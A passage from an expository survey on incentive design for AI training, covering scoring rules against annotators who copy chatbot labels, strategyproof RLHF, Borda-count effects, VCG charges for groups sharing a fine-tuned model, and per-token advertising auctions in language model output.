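Suppose half of a set of answers are unsafe, a chatbot labels 80 percent of them correctly, and careful annotators label 90 percent correctly. If the answers aren't sorted by the chatbot's label, two careful annotators match on 82 percent of shared items and 50 percent of unrelated ones, so each earns the difference, 0.32, on average. Two people who copy the chatbot's labels earn 0.5, like the annotators who shared a plug-in. After sorting, all the copied labels in a group are identical, so the copiers match as often on unrelated items as on shared ones and earn nothing. Careful annotators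 still earn about 0.20 because they notice when the chatbot is wrong.

This example assumes that the annotators' chatbot gives the same labels as the developer's. In practice, the same model can answer differently each time, and annotators may use another model. Zhang and colleagues prove that no strategy beats honesty by more than a small margin under two conditions. The developer's AI labels must account for nearly all of the connection between an annotator's AI label and the truth, and between the AI labels of different annotators. These conditions generally failed when they tested them on real labels.

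The weaker guarantee covers only "naive cheating", in which an annotator answers some items honestly and, on the rest, submits a label that ignores her own judgment, such as a random choice or a chatbot's answer. Honesty scores higher than naive cheating if, within the developer's groups, two people's labels are more closely related to each other than a person's labels are to a chatbot's, or two chatbots' labels are to each other. This condition generally held when the developer used the same model as the cheater. Without the sorting, GPT-4's labels in one dataset were more closely related to an expert's than two experts' labels were to each other, so a developer that guesses the wrong model may reward annotators who copy from a chatbot.

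Zhang and colleagues used 3,459 social media comments that people had rated for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and 10,461 comparisons between model answers. They replaced some annotators with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. They measured how often a randomly chosen original annotator would score higher than a randomly chosen cheater. On the comparisons, this happened 85 percent of the time with their rule and 65 to 70 percent of the time with four other methods. On the three kinds of comment rating, their rule beat the best alternative by only one or two percentage points.

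A developer that docked pay based on these scores would still punish many honest people. Some of the original annotators scored below the average cheater, although a few of them may have actually cheated. The test also involved no payments, so it shows how well the rule detects copying but not whether the rule would discourage it.

One of the four other methods counted agreement only when annotators' labels differed from the chatbot's. With only two possible labels, annotators could all earn full marks by reporting the opposite of the chatbot's label. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule they would earn nothing, because their labels would again be identical within each group.

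More elaborate cheating can still be profitable. An annotator might form her own judgment, consult a chatbot, and report "unsafe" if either answer is "unsafe". Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two annotators who combine their information this way earn more than honest ones. They consider the case unrealistic, since these annotators do all the work and then distort the result. But an annotator who changes her mind after reading a chatbot's explanation would be doing something similar without intending to cheat.

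The rule also depends on people having information that the chatbot lacks. The five models in the study are now old, and three of them were small even then. If a newer model predicted people's labels as well as other people do, little agreement would remain after the sorting, and a careful annotator would earn almost as little as one who copied the chatbot.

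## Can annotators who care about the outcome steer the trained model?

Unlike an annotator who copies a chatbot, one with a stake in the model cares which answer wins, and she may read every answer closely to lie about it effectively.

Suppose five people want a chatbot's answers to be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 paragraphs long, and the developer uses the average of their reports. If everyone is honest, the average is 4.6. If the person who wants 9 paragraphs says 20, it rises to 6.8. If the developer used the median (the middle report) instead, the length would be 4 in both cases. She could change the median only by reporting less than 4, which would make the answers shorter. Nobody else can gain by lying either, so the median is strategyproof here.

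The median works because each person has one favourite length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it. But answers also differ in accuracy, tone, political slant and much else, and people's preferences over whole answers don't fall along a single line.

### Training without payments

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether a training method can make honesty an annotator's best choice without any payments. (The next section covers charges that do this with money.) In their model, each of *k* annotators labels a fixed set of *n* comparisons. A known list of *d* features, such as length or number of bullet points, describes every answer, and each annotator has a weight for each feature. An answer's value to annotator *i* is the sum of its features multiplied by her weights:

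$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Here φ is the list of features and θ_i is annotator i's list of weights. Her labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so she usually picks the answer she values more. To lie, she labels as if she had different weights. She wants the trained model's answers to score well on her true weights, while the developer wants to maximize social welfare, which is the average value to all the annotators.

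Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two methods designed for annotators with different tastes can be manipulated. The first estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each quality of an answer, then maximises the average value. Suppose one annotator cares only about sources and another only about jokes. Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of sources and no jokes. With honest labels, A has a total value of 1 and B of 0.75, so A wins. If the first annotator pretends to dislike jokes as much as she likes sources, A's reported total drops to 0.5 and B wins. She gains, because B is worth 0.75 to her and A only 0.5. The same lie can also work against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to do as well as possible for the worst-off annotator.

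### Overstating a feature nobody cares about

A lie can also do far more damage than this. The following example is adapted from Kleine Buening and colleagues, with round numbers. Four annotators care only about accuracy and a fifth cares only about political slant, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. Answer A scores 10 for accuracy and zero for everything else. Answer B scores 0.1 for slant and 10 for bullet points.

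If everyone is honest, A has a total value of 40 and B has 0.1. But if the fifth annotator labels as if she cared only about bullet points, with a weight of 5, B's reported total is 50 and the developer chooses it. She gains 0.1 and the other four lose 10 each. Exaggerating her real interest in slant wouldn't work, because B scores high on bullet points but has so little slant that a weight of 5 on slant would add only 0.5.

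Annotators choose between answers and don't report their weights directly, so a larger weight shows up as more consistent choices. If two answers differ only in that one has one more unit of bullet points, an annotator with a weight of 1 on bullet points chooses that answer 73 percent of the time, and an annotator with a weight of 5 chooses it 99 percent.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic annotator can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. But their example requires the honest annotators' preferences to be mild compared with the largest weight the method accepts. If the developer had capped weights at 1, the fifth annotator could have claimed a value of at most 10 for answer B, and A would still have won.

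### Why honesty can cost so much

A cap wouldn't solve the problem in general. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves only 1/*k* of the best possible social welfare, where *k* is the number of annotators, so with 100 annotators it achieves 1 percent.

The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting rules that pick a single winner when voters may rank the options in any order. If at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favourite.

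Suppose five annotators each vote for one of three answers, and ties between A and B go to A. Two vote for A and two for B. The fifth likes C best, then B, then A. If she votes honestly for C, A wins, so she does better to vote for B. A developer could change the rule to prevent this lie, but the theorem guarantees that some other lie would then benefit someone, unless the new rule is a dictatorship or allows only two answers to win. A majority vote between two answers, for example, is strategyproof. The theorem assumes that voters can rank the options in any order, so it doesn't cover the median of preferred lengths, where someone whose favourite length is 9 paragraphs won't prefer 2 to 5.

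Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem by turning an election into a training problem. They treat each option as a possible answer to one prompt and give each answer a feature of its own, so that annotators' weights can express any ranking. An annotator's favourite answer is worth 1 to her, her second choice slightly less than 1, and everything else almost nothing. The answer that the trained model gives is the winner of the election. If the training method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule, and the theorem leaves two possibilities:

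- The method always follows one annotator. Suppose her favourite is worthless to everyone else, and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method picks an answer with a total value of 1 when another has a total value of nearly *k*.
- Only two answers can ever win. Suppose everyone ranks both of them near the bottom. The total value is then close to zero.

Choosing at random doesn't help. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two options. Suppose each of *k* annotators has a favorite answer that is nearly worthless to the others, and all of them share a second choice that they value almost as much as their favorites. A randomly chosen dictator would pick her own favorite, for a total value of about 1, though the shared second choice is worth nearly *k*. If there are enough answers, the rules limited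 to two options will rarely pick the shared choice either.

More labels wouldn't help, because the argument applies even if the developer knows every reported preference exactly. But this is a worst case, and when annotators mostly agree, following any one of them leaves the others only slightly worse off.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues then add assumptions that rule out these worst cases and propose an algorithm called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's labels most probable. The algorithm has five steps:

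1. Estimate each annotator's weights from her own labels.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that would fit her labels reasonably well. The range shrinks as she labels more comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators. Each annotator's true weights could be anywhere in her range, so this step gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score every policy, meaning every way the model could answer, by its lowest value under any of those medians. This is the pessimistic part.
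5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In the earlier example, the five reported weights for bullet points are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. Their median is 0, so the lie has no effect. The median weight for accuracy is 1, and answer A wins.

The guarantee requires that the developer can adjust each feature independently, for example by making the model tell more jokes without making its answers longer or less accurate. The best policy then raises every feature with a positive median weight as far as possible and lowers every feature with a negative one, so only the sign of each median matters. If an annotator likes jokes and the median weight on jokes is positive, she has nothing to gain. If the median is negative, her own positive weight is already above it, and exaggerating that weight won't move the median.

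If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would always be an annotator's best choice. With a limited number of labels, an estimate can fall on the wrong side of zero, and she can reduce that risk by exaggerating. The algorithm is therefore only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, an annotator gains no more from lying than

$$C\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

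where *C* is a constant. Labelling four times as many comparisons halves this limit. The factor κ_i measures how well her comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour, and it is large if they leave some kind of behaviour nearly untested. Most guarantees in this field require data only about the best policy. Here the data must cover every policy, because a lie could push the model far from the best one.

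There is also a limit on how far social welfare can fall short of the best possible. Apart from constants, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where κ* measures how well the labels cover the best policy, for the annotator whose labels cover it worst. The left-hand part comes from using the median instead of the average and shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The right-hand part comes from errors in estimating the weights. Leaving aside the logarithms, going from 25 annotators to 100 halves the median error but quadruples the estimation error. To halve both, each annotator would have to label 64 times as many comparisons.

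The limit on the median error looks too optimistic. The proof treats the median of many annotators' weights as close to their average whenever extreme weights are rare, which is reasonable only if opinions are spread evenly around the average. If 60 percent of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and 40 percent give it −4, the median is 1 and the average is −1, however many annotators there are. The algorithm would then maximise a feature that does more harm than good. Convergence to the best policy therefore seems to need a further assumption, such as symmetry.

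Linear rewards are also a serious restriction, and they rule out the example of preferred lengths. An annotator with a single weight for length wants answers to be as long or as short as possible, never 4 paragraphs. The developer could allow for a favourite length by adding the square of the length as another feature, but the features would then no longer be freely adjustable, because the length determines its square.

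A company would also need enough labels from each annotator to estimate her weights separately. Kleine Buening and colleagues give proofs but no experiments, so it isn't clear how many labels that would take.

### Paying annotators in influence

In Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, annotators earn influence by being accurate. Training takes place in rounds, perhaps one a week. In each round, every annotator states the probability that one answer is better than another, for a batch of pairs. The developer trains the model on a weighted average of these reports and releases it, then learns from customers which answers they actually prefer. It updates each annotator's weight, which here means her share of influence, by the rule

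$$w_{t+1} = w_t\left(1-\alpha \times \text{average of } (\hat p - p)^2\right)$$

where *p̂* is her report, *p* is 1 if customers preferred the first answer and 0 if they didn't, and α sets how quickly errors reduce her influence.

This is the quadratic scoring rule from the discussion of checkable answers, with influence in place of money. Suppose an annotator is 70 percent sure about each pair and α is 0.1. After 50 rounds, she can expect to keep about 35 percent of her original weight if she reports 70 percent, and 22 percent if she claims certainty. Everyone's weight falls over time, but only relative weights matter, so she can expect about 1.6 times as much influence if she reports honestly as if she claims certainty.

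Hao and Duan judge the method by its *regret*, which is its total squared error minus that of the annotator who turns out to be the most accurate. If the developer always gives *N* annotators equal weight, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds *T*. Under their rule it is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

so the average regret per round approaches zero. It may do so slowly. With five annotators and 100 rounds, the limit is 0.27 per round, which is no reassurance, because someone who always answered 50 percent would have an error of only 0.25. At one round a week, it would take about 56 years for the limit to fall to 0.05. The method may do much better than this in practice. In a simulation with five annotators, the most accurate ones gained relative weight within 100 rounds, but Hao and Duan generated the annotators' preferences and the customers' verdicts at random.

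They also find that the median fails, because their annotators want influence for its own sake. Under the median, an annotator has influence only if her report is the one chosen, so she does best to report the number she expects everyone else to report. This does not contradict the case for the median above, because Kleine Buening and colleagues' annotators want the model to behave in a certain way and see no value in being the median in itself.

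This difference also limits what reweighting can do about partisans. A partisan could build up influence by labelling recipes and then use it on a few political comparisons. Her labels would count for less afterwards, but the developer would already have trained the model on the political ones. The proof that annotators will report honestly also assumes that each annotator expects customers to share her preferences. An annotator who knows her tastes are unusual would do better to report the customers' tastes, which is fine if the developer wants a forecast of what customers will like but not if it wants her own opinion.

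### Ordinary training as a Borda count

Most developers pool everyone's labels and fit one reward model, without estimating each annotator's weights or adjusting her influence. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this procedure ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is its average share of wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

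Under the Borda count, annotators can help their favourite by marking down its closest rival. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. If everyone is honest, B comes first, because every annotator ranks it above C. But if some of A's supporters, making up a quarter of all annotators, claim to prefer C to B, then A comes first, as the right-hand column shows.

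| Answer | Average share of wins, honest labels | Average share of wins, a quarter falsely prefer C to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 57.5% |
| C | 20% | 32.5% |

The lie puts A in first place. It doesn't raise A's own score at all, but it lowers B's.

Another example, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, suggests who might want to do this. A company asks users of a college-admissions chatbot whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students badly. A click doesn't record how much a choice matters, so a student who needs the grant could give her preference more weight only by marking down other answers she finds useful.

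Many datasets contain only two answers per prompt, so an annotator has no third answer to promote above the rival. The annotator would instead have to mark down similar answers to other prompts and rely on the reward model to generalise.

### One vote per question

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof vote on each question as annotators' choices become more certain.

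They also assume linear rewards. In their model, the trained model faces the same mix of questions that the annotators judged. Each question is a choice between two answers, and the trained model picks each answer with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives. For question *z*, let μ_z be the share of labels that favour the first answer and α_z the difference between the two answers' features. The effect of the trained model, compared with choosing at random, is then the average over all questions of

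$$\left(\mu_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\alpha_z$$

This makes the trained model worth exactly as much to each annotator as a procedure that picks one annotator at random for each question and copies her choice. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, the procedure is a vote on each question. An annotator's vote makes her chosen answer more likely on that question and doesn't change the value of her other votes, so she does best to vote honestly every time.

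This is compatible with the Borda result because the two describe different uses of the same scores. When a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to pooled labels, the fitted model picks each answer, averaged over its comparisons, as often as the annotators did. In the table, that is 60 percent of the time for A, whether or not anyone lies. If the trained model answers with those probabilities, the liars get A no more often, and they get C more often and B less often, although they prefer B to C. But if the developer trains the model to give only the highest-scoring answer, their lie changes that answer from B to A. Annotators should therefore have an incentive to lie again when a developer optimises hard for the reward model's score, with only a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

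The result also seems to conflict with the one about overstated features. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the difference to what an annotator can change. When her choices are noisy, she can exaggerate how strongly she prefers an answer. Suppose she would honestly choose the longer answer 73 percent of the time and is one of ten annotators with equal influence. If she chooses it every time instead, she raises the model's chance of giving it by 2.7 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, with noisy choices, exaggerating more always benefits her more, so no level of exaggeration is optimal. When an annotator's honest choices always match her preferences, she can only reverse them, which hurts her.

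The bullet-point example fits this explanation. The fifth annotator prefers answer B to answer A by only 0.1, so her honest labels would favour B 52.5 percent of the time. By pretending to love bullet points, she chooses B almost every time, which exaggerates the strength of her preference on that pair but doesn't reverse it.

Calling this dishonest is a little odd, because an annotator who is asked for the better answer and always picks the one she prefers is following instructions. She counts as a liar in these models because honest annotators sometimes choose the answer they like less. Real annotators probably waver too, as the inconsistent scores reported by Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, so they could gain influence by choosing their preferred answer more consistently, most of all on close comparisons.

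Letting annotators vote on each question doesn't avoid the losses that come with honesty either. If annotators have equal influence on every question and always choose the answer they prefer, RLHF is equivalent to choosing a dictator at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. The worst cases arise when a few people feel strongly about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite, as with the Pell Grant.

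They also calculated the loss on four sets of real choices, about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems and model responses. The set on model responses covered 2,387 annotators. In all four, the random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, because the preferences lacked the structure that produces the worst cases. But on the model responses, it left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

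### Modelled or observed?

None of these papers documents a paid annotator who manipulated a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what such an annotator could achieve, and Hao and Duan simulate annotators with random numbers. Siththaranjan and colleagues take the incentive to misreport from voting theory. Wojtowicz and colleagues use real choices but treat them as sincere. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting and market rules built with machine learning, lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

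Manipulation would be hard to find in existing data, because someone who loves bullet points and someone who pretends to can submit the same labels. Researchers could instead run an experiment that gives some annotators a known stake, such as a bonus if the trained model recommends a particular brand, and compare their labels with those of annotators without the bonus.

A lone annotator in a large pool has little to gain. If the pool in the example about longer answers had 1,000 people instead of ten, one annotator who always chose the longer answer would shift the model by less than 0.03 percentage points. The risk is greater if many annotators coordinate, or if only a handful of people label the comparisons on a subject such as gun control.

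## Can charges make groups report honestly what they want from a model?

When only a few parties decide how a model behaves, each can gain a lot by exaggerating. The last section's training rules discourage this without money, but in the worst case they give up nearly all the social welfare. A developer that can charge participants can instead use the *VCG payment*, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. The developer picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges each participant for the loss its report causes the others.

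### Paying for the loss to others

Suppose three groups share a model and the developer must choose between policies A and B. In thousands of dollars, group 1 values A at 10 and B at 0. Groups 2 and 3 value B at 6 and 3, and both value A at 0. If everyone reports honestly, A wins by 10 to 9. Without group 1, B would have won and been worth 9 to the other two groups, so group 1 pays 9 and comes out ahead by 1. Groups 2 and 3 pay nothing, because A would have won without either of them.

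Suppose group 2 claims that B is worth 8 to it. B then wins by 11 to 10. Without group 2, the others would have had A, which is worth 10 to them, instead of B, which is worth 3. Group 2 pays the difference, so it is charged 7 for something worth 6 to it. Group 1 can't gain by lying either, because any claim above 9 wins A at the same price of 9, and any claim below 9 loses it.

If *b_j(x)* is the value that participant *j* reports for outcome *x*, and *x\** is the outcome with the highest total, participant *i* pays

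$$\max_x \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x^*)$$

Her own report affects this only by changing which outcome wins. The developer also has to keep the money. If it passed group 1's payment on to groups 2 and 3, group 2 could claim 6.9 instead of 6. A would still win, but group 1's payment would rise to 9.9.

### One model for several groups

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply this idea to groups that share a fine-tuned model because separate ones would cost too much. Their examples are departments of one company and hospitals in one city. Each group reports its number of members and a reward model that scores every possible answer. The scores can't be negative, and the developer scales them so that each group's highest score is 1 or so that its scores add up to 1. A trained model is worth its average score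 to each member. The developer trains the model θ that maximises

$$W(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(\theta) - D(\theta,\theta_0)$$

where *w_i* is the size of group *i*, *v_i* is the model's value to each member, and *D* is the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model θ₀.

Take two hospitals and a starting model that gives brief and detailed answers equally often. Hospital 1 would value a model that was always brief at $100,000 and one that was always detailed at $50,000. Hospital 2 has the opposite preferences. If *D* is the KL divergence, the most common penalty, with weight λ, the best model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

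$$\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{total reported value of } x}{\lambda}\right)$$

With honest reports, the two totals are equal and the model keeps its even split. But if λ is $50,000 and Hospital 1 claims that detailed answers are worthless to it, the model gives brief answers 73 percent of the time.

Sun and colleagues prove that, without charges, a group can always gain by understating how much it values its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report. The proof covers any group that puts some value on every answer but doesn't value them all equally. A group whose lowest score is already zero can't understate it further, but Sun and colleagues give conditions under which it can gain from a different lie, and argue that these conditions will usually hold.

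To remove the temptation, the developer charges each group

$$W_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\theta)$$

Here *W*₋ᵢ is the total welfare without group *i*'s own share, and θ₋ᵢ is the model the developer would have trained if the group hadn't taken part. This is an *affine-maximiser payment*, a generalisation of VCG that treats the penalty *D* as a loss to one more participant. Hospital 1's payment, to the nearest $500, is calculated as follows.

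| Hospital 1's claim about detailed answers | Brief answers | Value to Hospital 1 | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $50,000 (true) | 50% | $75,000 | $6,000 | $69,000 |
| Worth nothing | 73% | $86,500 | $23,000 | $63,500 |

The proof takes only a few steps. A group's value minus its charge is

$$w_i v_i(\theta) + W_{-i}(\theta) - W_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) = W(\theta) - W_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$$

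The group can't affect the last term. *W*(θ) is the total welfare, counted with the group's true values, which is what the developer maximises if the group reports honestly. So reporting both scores and sizes honestly is best for the group, whatever the others report. The proof also shows that an honest group does at least as well as it would by staying out and using the others' model for free.

### How much freedom the developer has

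Sun and colleagues show that a developer has little room to find a cheaper or simpler charge. If group sizes are public, any two payment rules that make honesty a group's best choice under the same training rule differ only by an amount that the group's own report can't change. This is because the developer can get from any set of scores to any other in tiny steps, and keeping honesty best at each step determines how the charge must change.

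Group sizes are whole numbers, so when sizes are private, there are gaps between the sizes a group can report. Sun and colleagues connect the different sizes by considering a group that likes all answers equally. The size this group claims doesn't affect the model, so its charge has to be the same at every size. This argument requires that small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the model, which holds for the KL penalty.

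The developer can still add a fixed fee or pay a fixed sum. But it can't count on a fee to cover the cost of training, because in some cases even a small fee would make an honest group better off with no model. In the opening example, if all three groups wanted A, none would pay anything, and the developer would still have to pay for computing.

### When the numbers or the training are imperfect

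Sun and colleagues prove that if every score the developer uses is off by at most ε, a group of w_i members can gain at most 2*w_i*ε by misreporting its scores. For a group of five and errors of up to 0.01, the limit is 0.1, while a perfect model would be worth 5 to the group if the group's top score is 1.

This theorem covers errors in the reward models, but not training that stops short of the best model. The proof of honesty suggests a limit on the gain from lying in that case too. If honest reports lead to a model whose total welfare is within δ of the maximum, a group can gain at most δ by lying, because its net benefit is total welfare minus an amount it can't affect. This limit may be too loose to help the developer much, since δ is a shortfall in all the groups' combined welfare. With a hundred equal groups, a shortfall of 1 percent of total welfare is as large as one group's whole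 share.

Calculating the charges exactly is also expensive. The developer has to train one extra model for each group, so ten groups require eleven training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The developer can save versions of the model during the main run and use the best of these for the others in place of θ₋ᵢ. This needs no extra training, but a group's report influences which versions exist, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be best.
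- It can train each extra model only briefly. Honesty remains best, but a charge can turn out negative, and the developer then owes the group money.

### What the experiments tested

Sun and colleagues tested the charges on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. In one test, group 1 wanted harmless answers and group 2 wanted funny ones. In another, one group cared about the faithfulness of summaries and the other about their general quality. Sun and colleagues trained a model for each goal, blended the models in various proportions and chose the blend with the highest welfare. Group 1 could overstate its size or exaggerate its disagreement with group 2. Either lie got it a blend it liked better, but once the charge was counted, it always did best by reporting honestly.

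Another simulation used published scores for models that balance helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Group 1, which had four members, wanted helpfulness. A group of five wanted harmlessness, and a group of three wanted humour.

| Size group 1 claims | Value to group 1 | Charge | Value minus charge | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
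| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

As in the proof, group 1's value minus its charge equals total welfare minus 6.51 in every row, where 6.51 is the most the other groups could have had without group 1. Honesty was bound to do best with charges, because a developer choosing from a fixed list can find the exact optimum. The simulation is more informative about what happens without charges, when group 1 nearly quadruples its own value and cuts total welfare by 42 percent by tripling its claimed size.

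No real group took part in any of these tests, so they don't show whether a hospital could say what a model is worth to it, or whether it would trust the formula enough to be honest.

### Charging individual annotators

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar charge for individual annotators. Each annotator reports how strongly she favours each answer to a question, as percentages that add up to 100. The developer pools these opinions and trains the model on the result.

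Some ways of pooling are easy to exploit. One takes the lowest percentage that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100. Suppose one annotator wants the first answer to get 60 percent and all the others give it 20. If she reports 60 honestly, the pooled figure is 33 percent. If she claims 87 instead, the pooled figure rises to the 60 percent she wants.

Park and colleagues instead choose the pooled opinion with the smallest total distance from all the reports, and charge each annotator for the distance she adds for the others. With squared distance, which is simpler than the measures they use, the pooled opinion is the average. If there are three annotators, the one who favours the first answer has these options:

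| Her report | Pooled opinion | Her own distance | Charge | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (true) | 33% | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 100% | 47% | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

The two proposals differ in what people report and what they are assumed to want. In Sun and colleagues' proposal, groups submit scores for all possible answers, plus a headcount, and care about what the trained model produces. Park and colleagues' annotators submit percentages for one question at a time and care only about how close the pooled opinion is to their own, before any training. The charge is therefore easy to compute and needs no extra training runs. But an annotator who wants to influence the model's behaviour may care about a question for reasons that the distance between the two opinions doesn't capture. Park and colleagues prove that their charge makes honesty the best strategy, but their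 experiments cover learning and combining different people's preferences and don't test the charge.

### Whose money counts

A VCG payment measures how much people value a result by what they would pay for it. If group 1 is a wealthy firm and groups 2 and 3 are small charities, A may win only because the firm has more money.

Neither proposal allows for such differences. Park and colleagues assume that a given distance is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If the annotator in the table cared ten times as much about her own distance, her total cost would be 0.75 if she reported honestly and 0.32 if she claimed 100 percent, so she would lie. In Sun and colleagues' model, a group whose members would each pay ten times the assumed amount would do best to claim ten times its true size. The reported size would then measure willingness to pay rather than the number of people. The developer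 could check headcounts, but the group would then again have a reason to exaggerate its scores.

One reply is to give poorer groups more weight. If the developer counts each dollar from groups 2 and 3 twice, B wins by 18 to 10. To keep honest reporting each group's best strategy, the developer also divides each group's charge by its weight, so group 2 pays 2 and group 3 pays nothing. The weights must come from something the groups can't manipulate, such as audited budgets. A developer could also try to protect the worst-off group directly, as MaxMin-RLHF does, but Sun and colleagues' payment works only when the goal is a sum of the groups' values.

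Some values may have no price. A hospital can perhaps estimate how much staff time a better model would save, but an annotator who objects to a model's answers on abortion may not accept any sum to tolerate them. Even people who could name a price may find it easier to compare two options. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts VCG to such comparisons in resource allocation problems. But a comparison between two answers shows only which one a person prefers. To learn how many dollars the difference is worth to her, a developer would have to include money in the comparison, for example by asking her whether she would rather have answer A alone or answer B plus $5.

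### Collusion and false identities

The charges guarantee only that no group can gain by lying alone. In the opening example, groups 2 and 3 could agree to claim that B is worth 11 to each of them. B would win by 22 to 10, and it would still win if either group dropped out, so neither would pay anything. Total welfare would fall from 10 to 9. Neither group could gain by breaking the agreement.

Group 2 could even get B without paying by acting alone, if it registers as two groups that each claim 11. This would be difficult for hospitals and company departments, because the developer knows who they are and can sign contracts with them. It would be much easier for an online annotator with several accounts.

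### Charging people who expect wages

Kleine Buening and colleagues call payment schemes of this kind "often impractical in real-world applications". Annotators normally get paid for their opinions, and Park and colleagues concede that developers don't usually impose such costs. But they argue that a government wanting a single model for everyone could do so through taxes, and that a large AI company might be able to use negative payments.

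A developer could also pay a fixed wage and deduct the charge from it. The wage doesn't affect the incentive to be honest, because it is the same whatever the annotator reports. But if the charge exceeded the wage, she would owe money, and capping the charge would make large lies profitable again. So that nobody owes money, the developer could instead pay each participant the value that the others report for the chosen outcome. Honesty would still be best in the opening example, but groups 2 and 3 would receive 10 each, so the developer would spend 20 to settle a choice worth 10.

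Instead of charging annotators, a developer could reduce their influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) gives less weight to workers whose feedback proves inaccurate, much as Hao and Duan do. Annotators with little money would then be at no disadvantage, but the developer would need a way to check accuracy afterwards, which doesn't exist for many questions of value.

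Neither a charge nor a strategyproof training rule gives an annotator who has no stake in the model a reason to read the answers. Charges make more sense for customers who already expect to pay, such as the hospitals Sun and colleagues describe, or for advertisers bidding to influence what a model writes.

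## How do auctions over a model's output work?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to learn a musical instrument online. A company that gives online lessons and a shop that sells instruments would each pay for a mention, while the person asking just wants good advice. The hospitals in the last section had to decide only once how to train a shared model, but advertisers compete at every question. The platform therefore needs an auction that runs in seconds and gives each advertiser a reason to state honestly what a mention is worth to it.

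Search engines already auction ad slots in the time it takes to answer a query. Advertisers bid on keywords, the search engine predicts how often people will click each ad in each slot, and the auction fills the slots. Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Online Advertisements with LLMs*, explain why chatbots can't simply copy this. A search ad looks the same every time, so the search engine can learn its click rate from experience, but a chatbot words each mention differently. The value of a mention also depends on wording that may not exist yet when the advertiser bids. Because an ad inside an answer can make the answer worse, Feizi and colleagues want the platform to predict the reader's satisfaction separately from clicks and consider both when it picks a winner.

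### One word at a time

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and drawing one at random. (Strictly, it draws tokens, which can be parts of words.) Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, hold an auction for each draw. Every advertiser has its own language model and submits one number as its bid. In the simplest version, the platform averages the models' probabilities, giving each model a weight equal to its bid:

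$$q(t) = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,p_i(t)}{\sum_i b_i}$$

Here *p_i(t)* is the probability that advertiser *i*'s model gives word *t*, and *b_i* is its bid. Suppose an airline bids 2 and its model gives "fly" a probability of 0.6, while a resort bids 1 and its model gives "fly" 0.1. The next word is "fly" with probability (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1)/3, or 0.433. The platform draws a word, adds it to the text and repeats.

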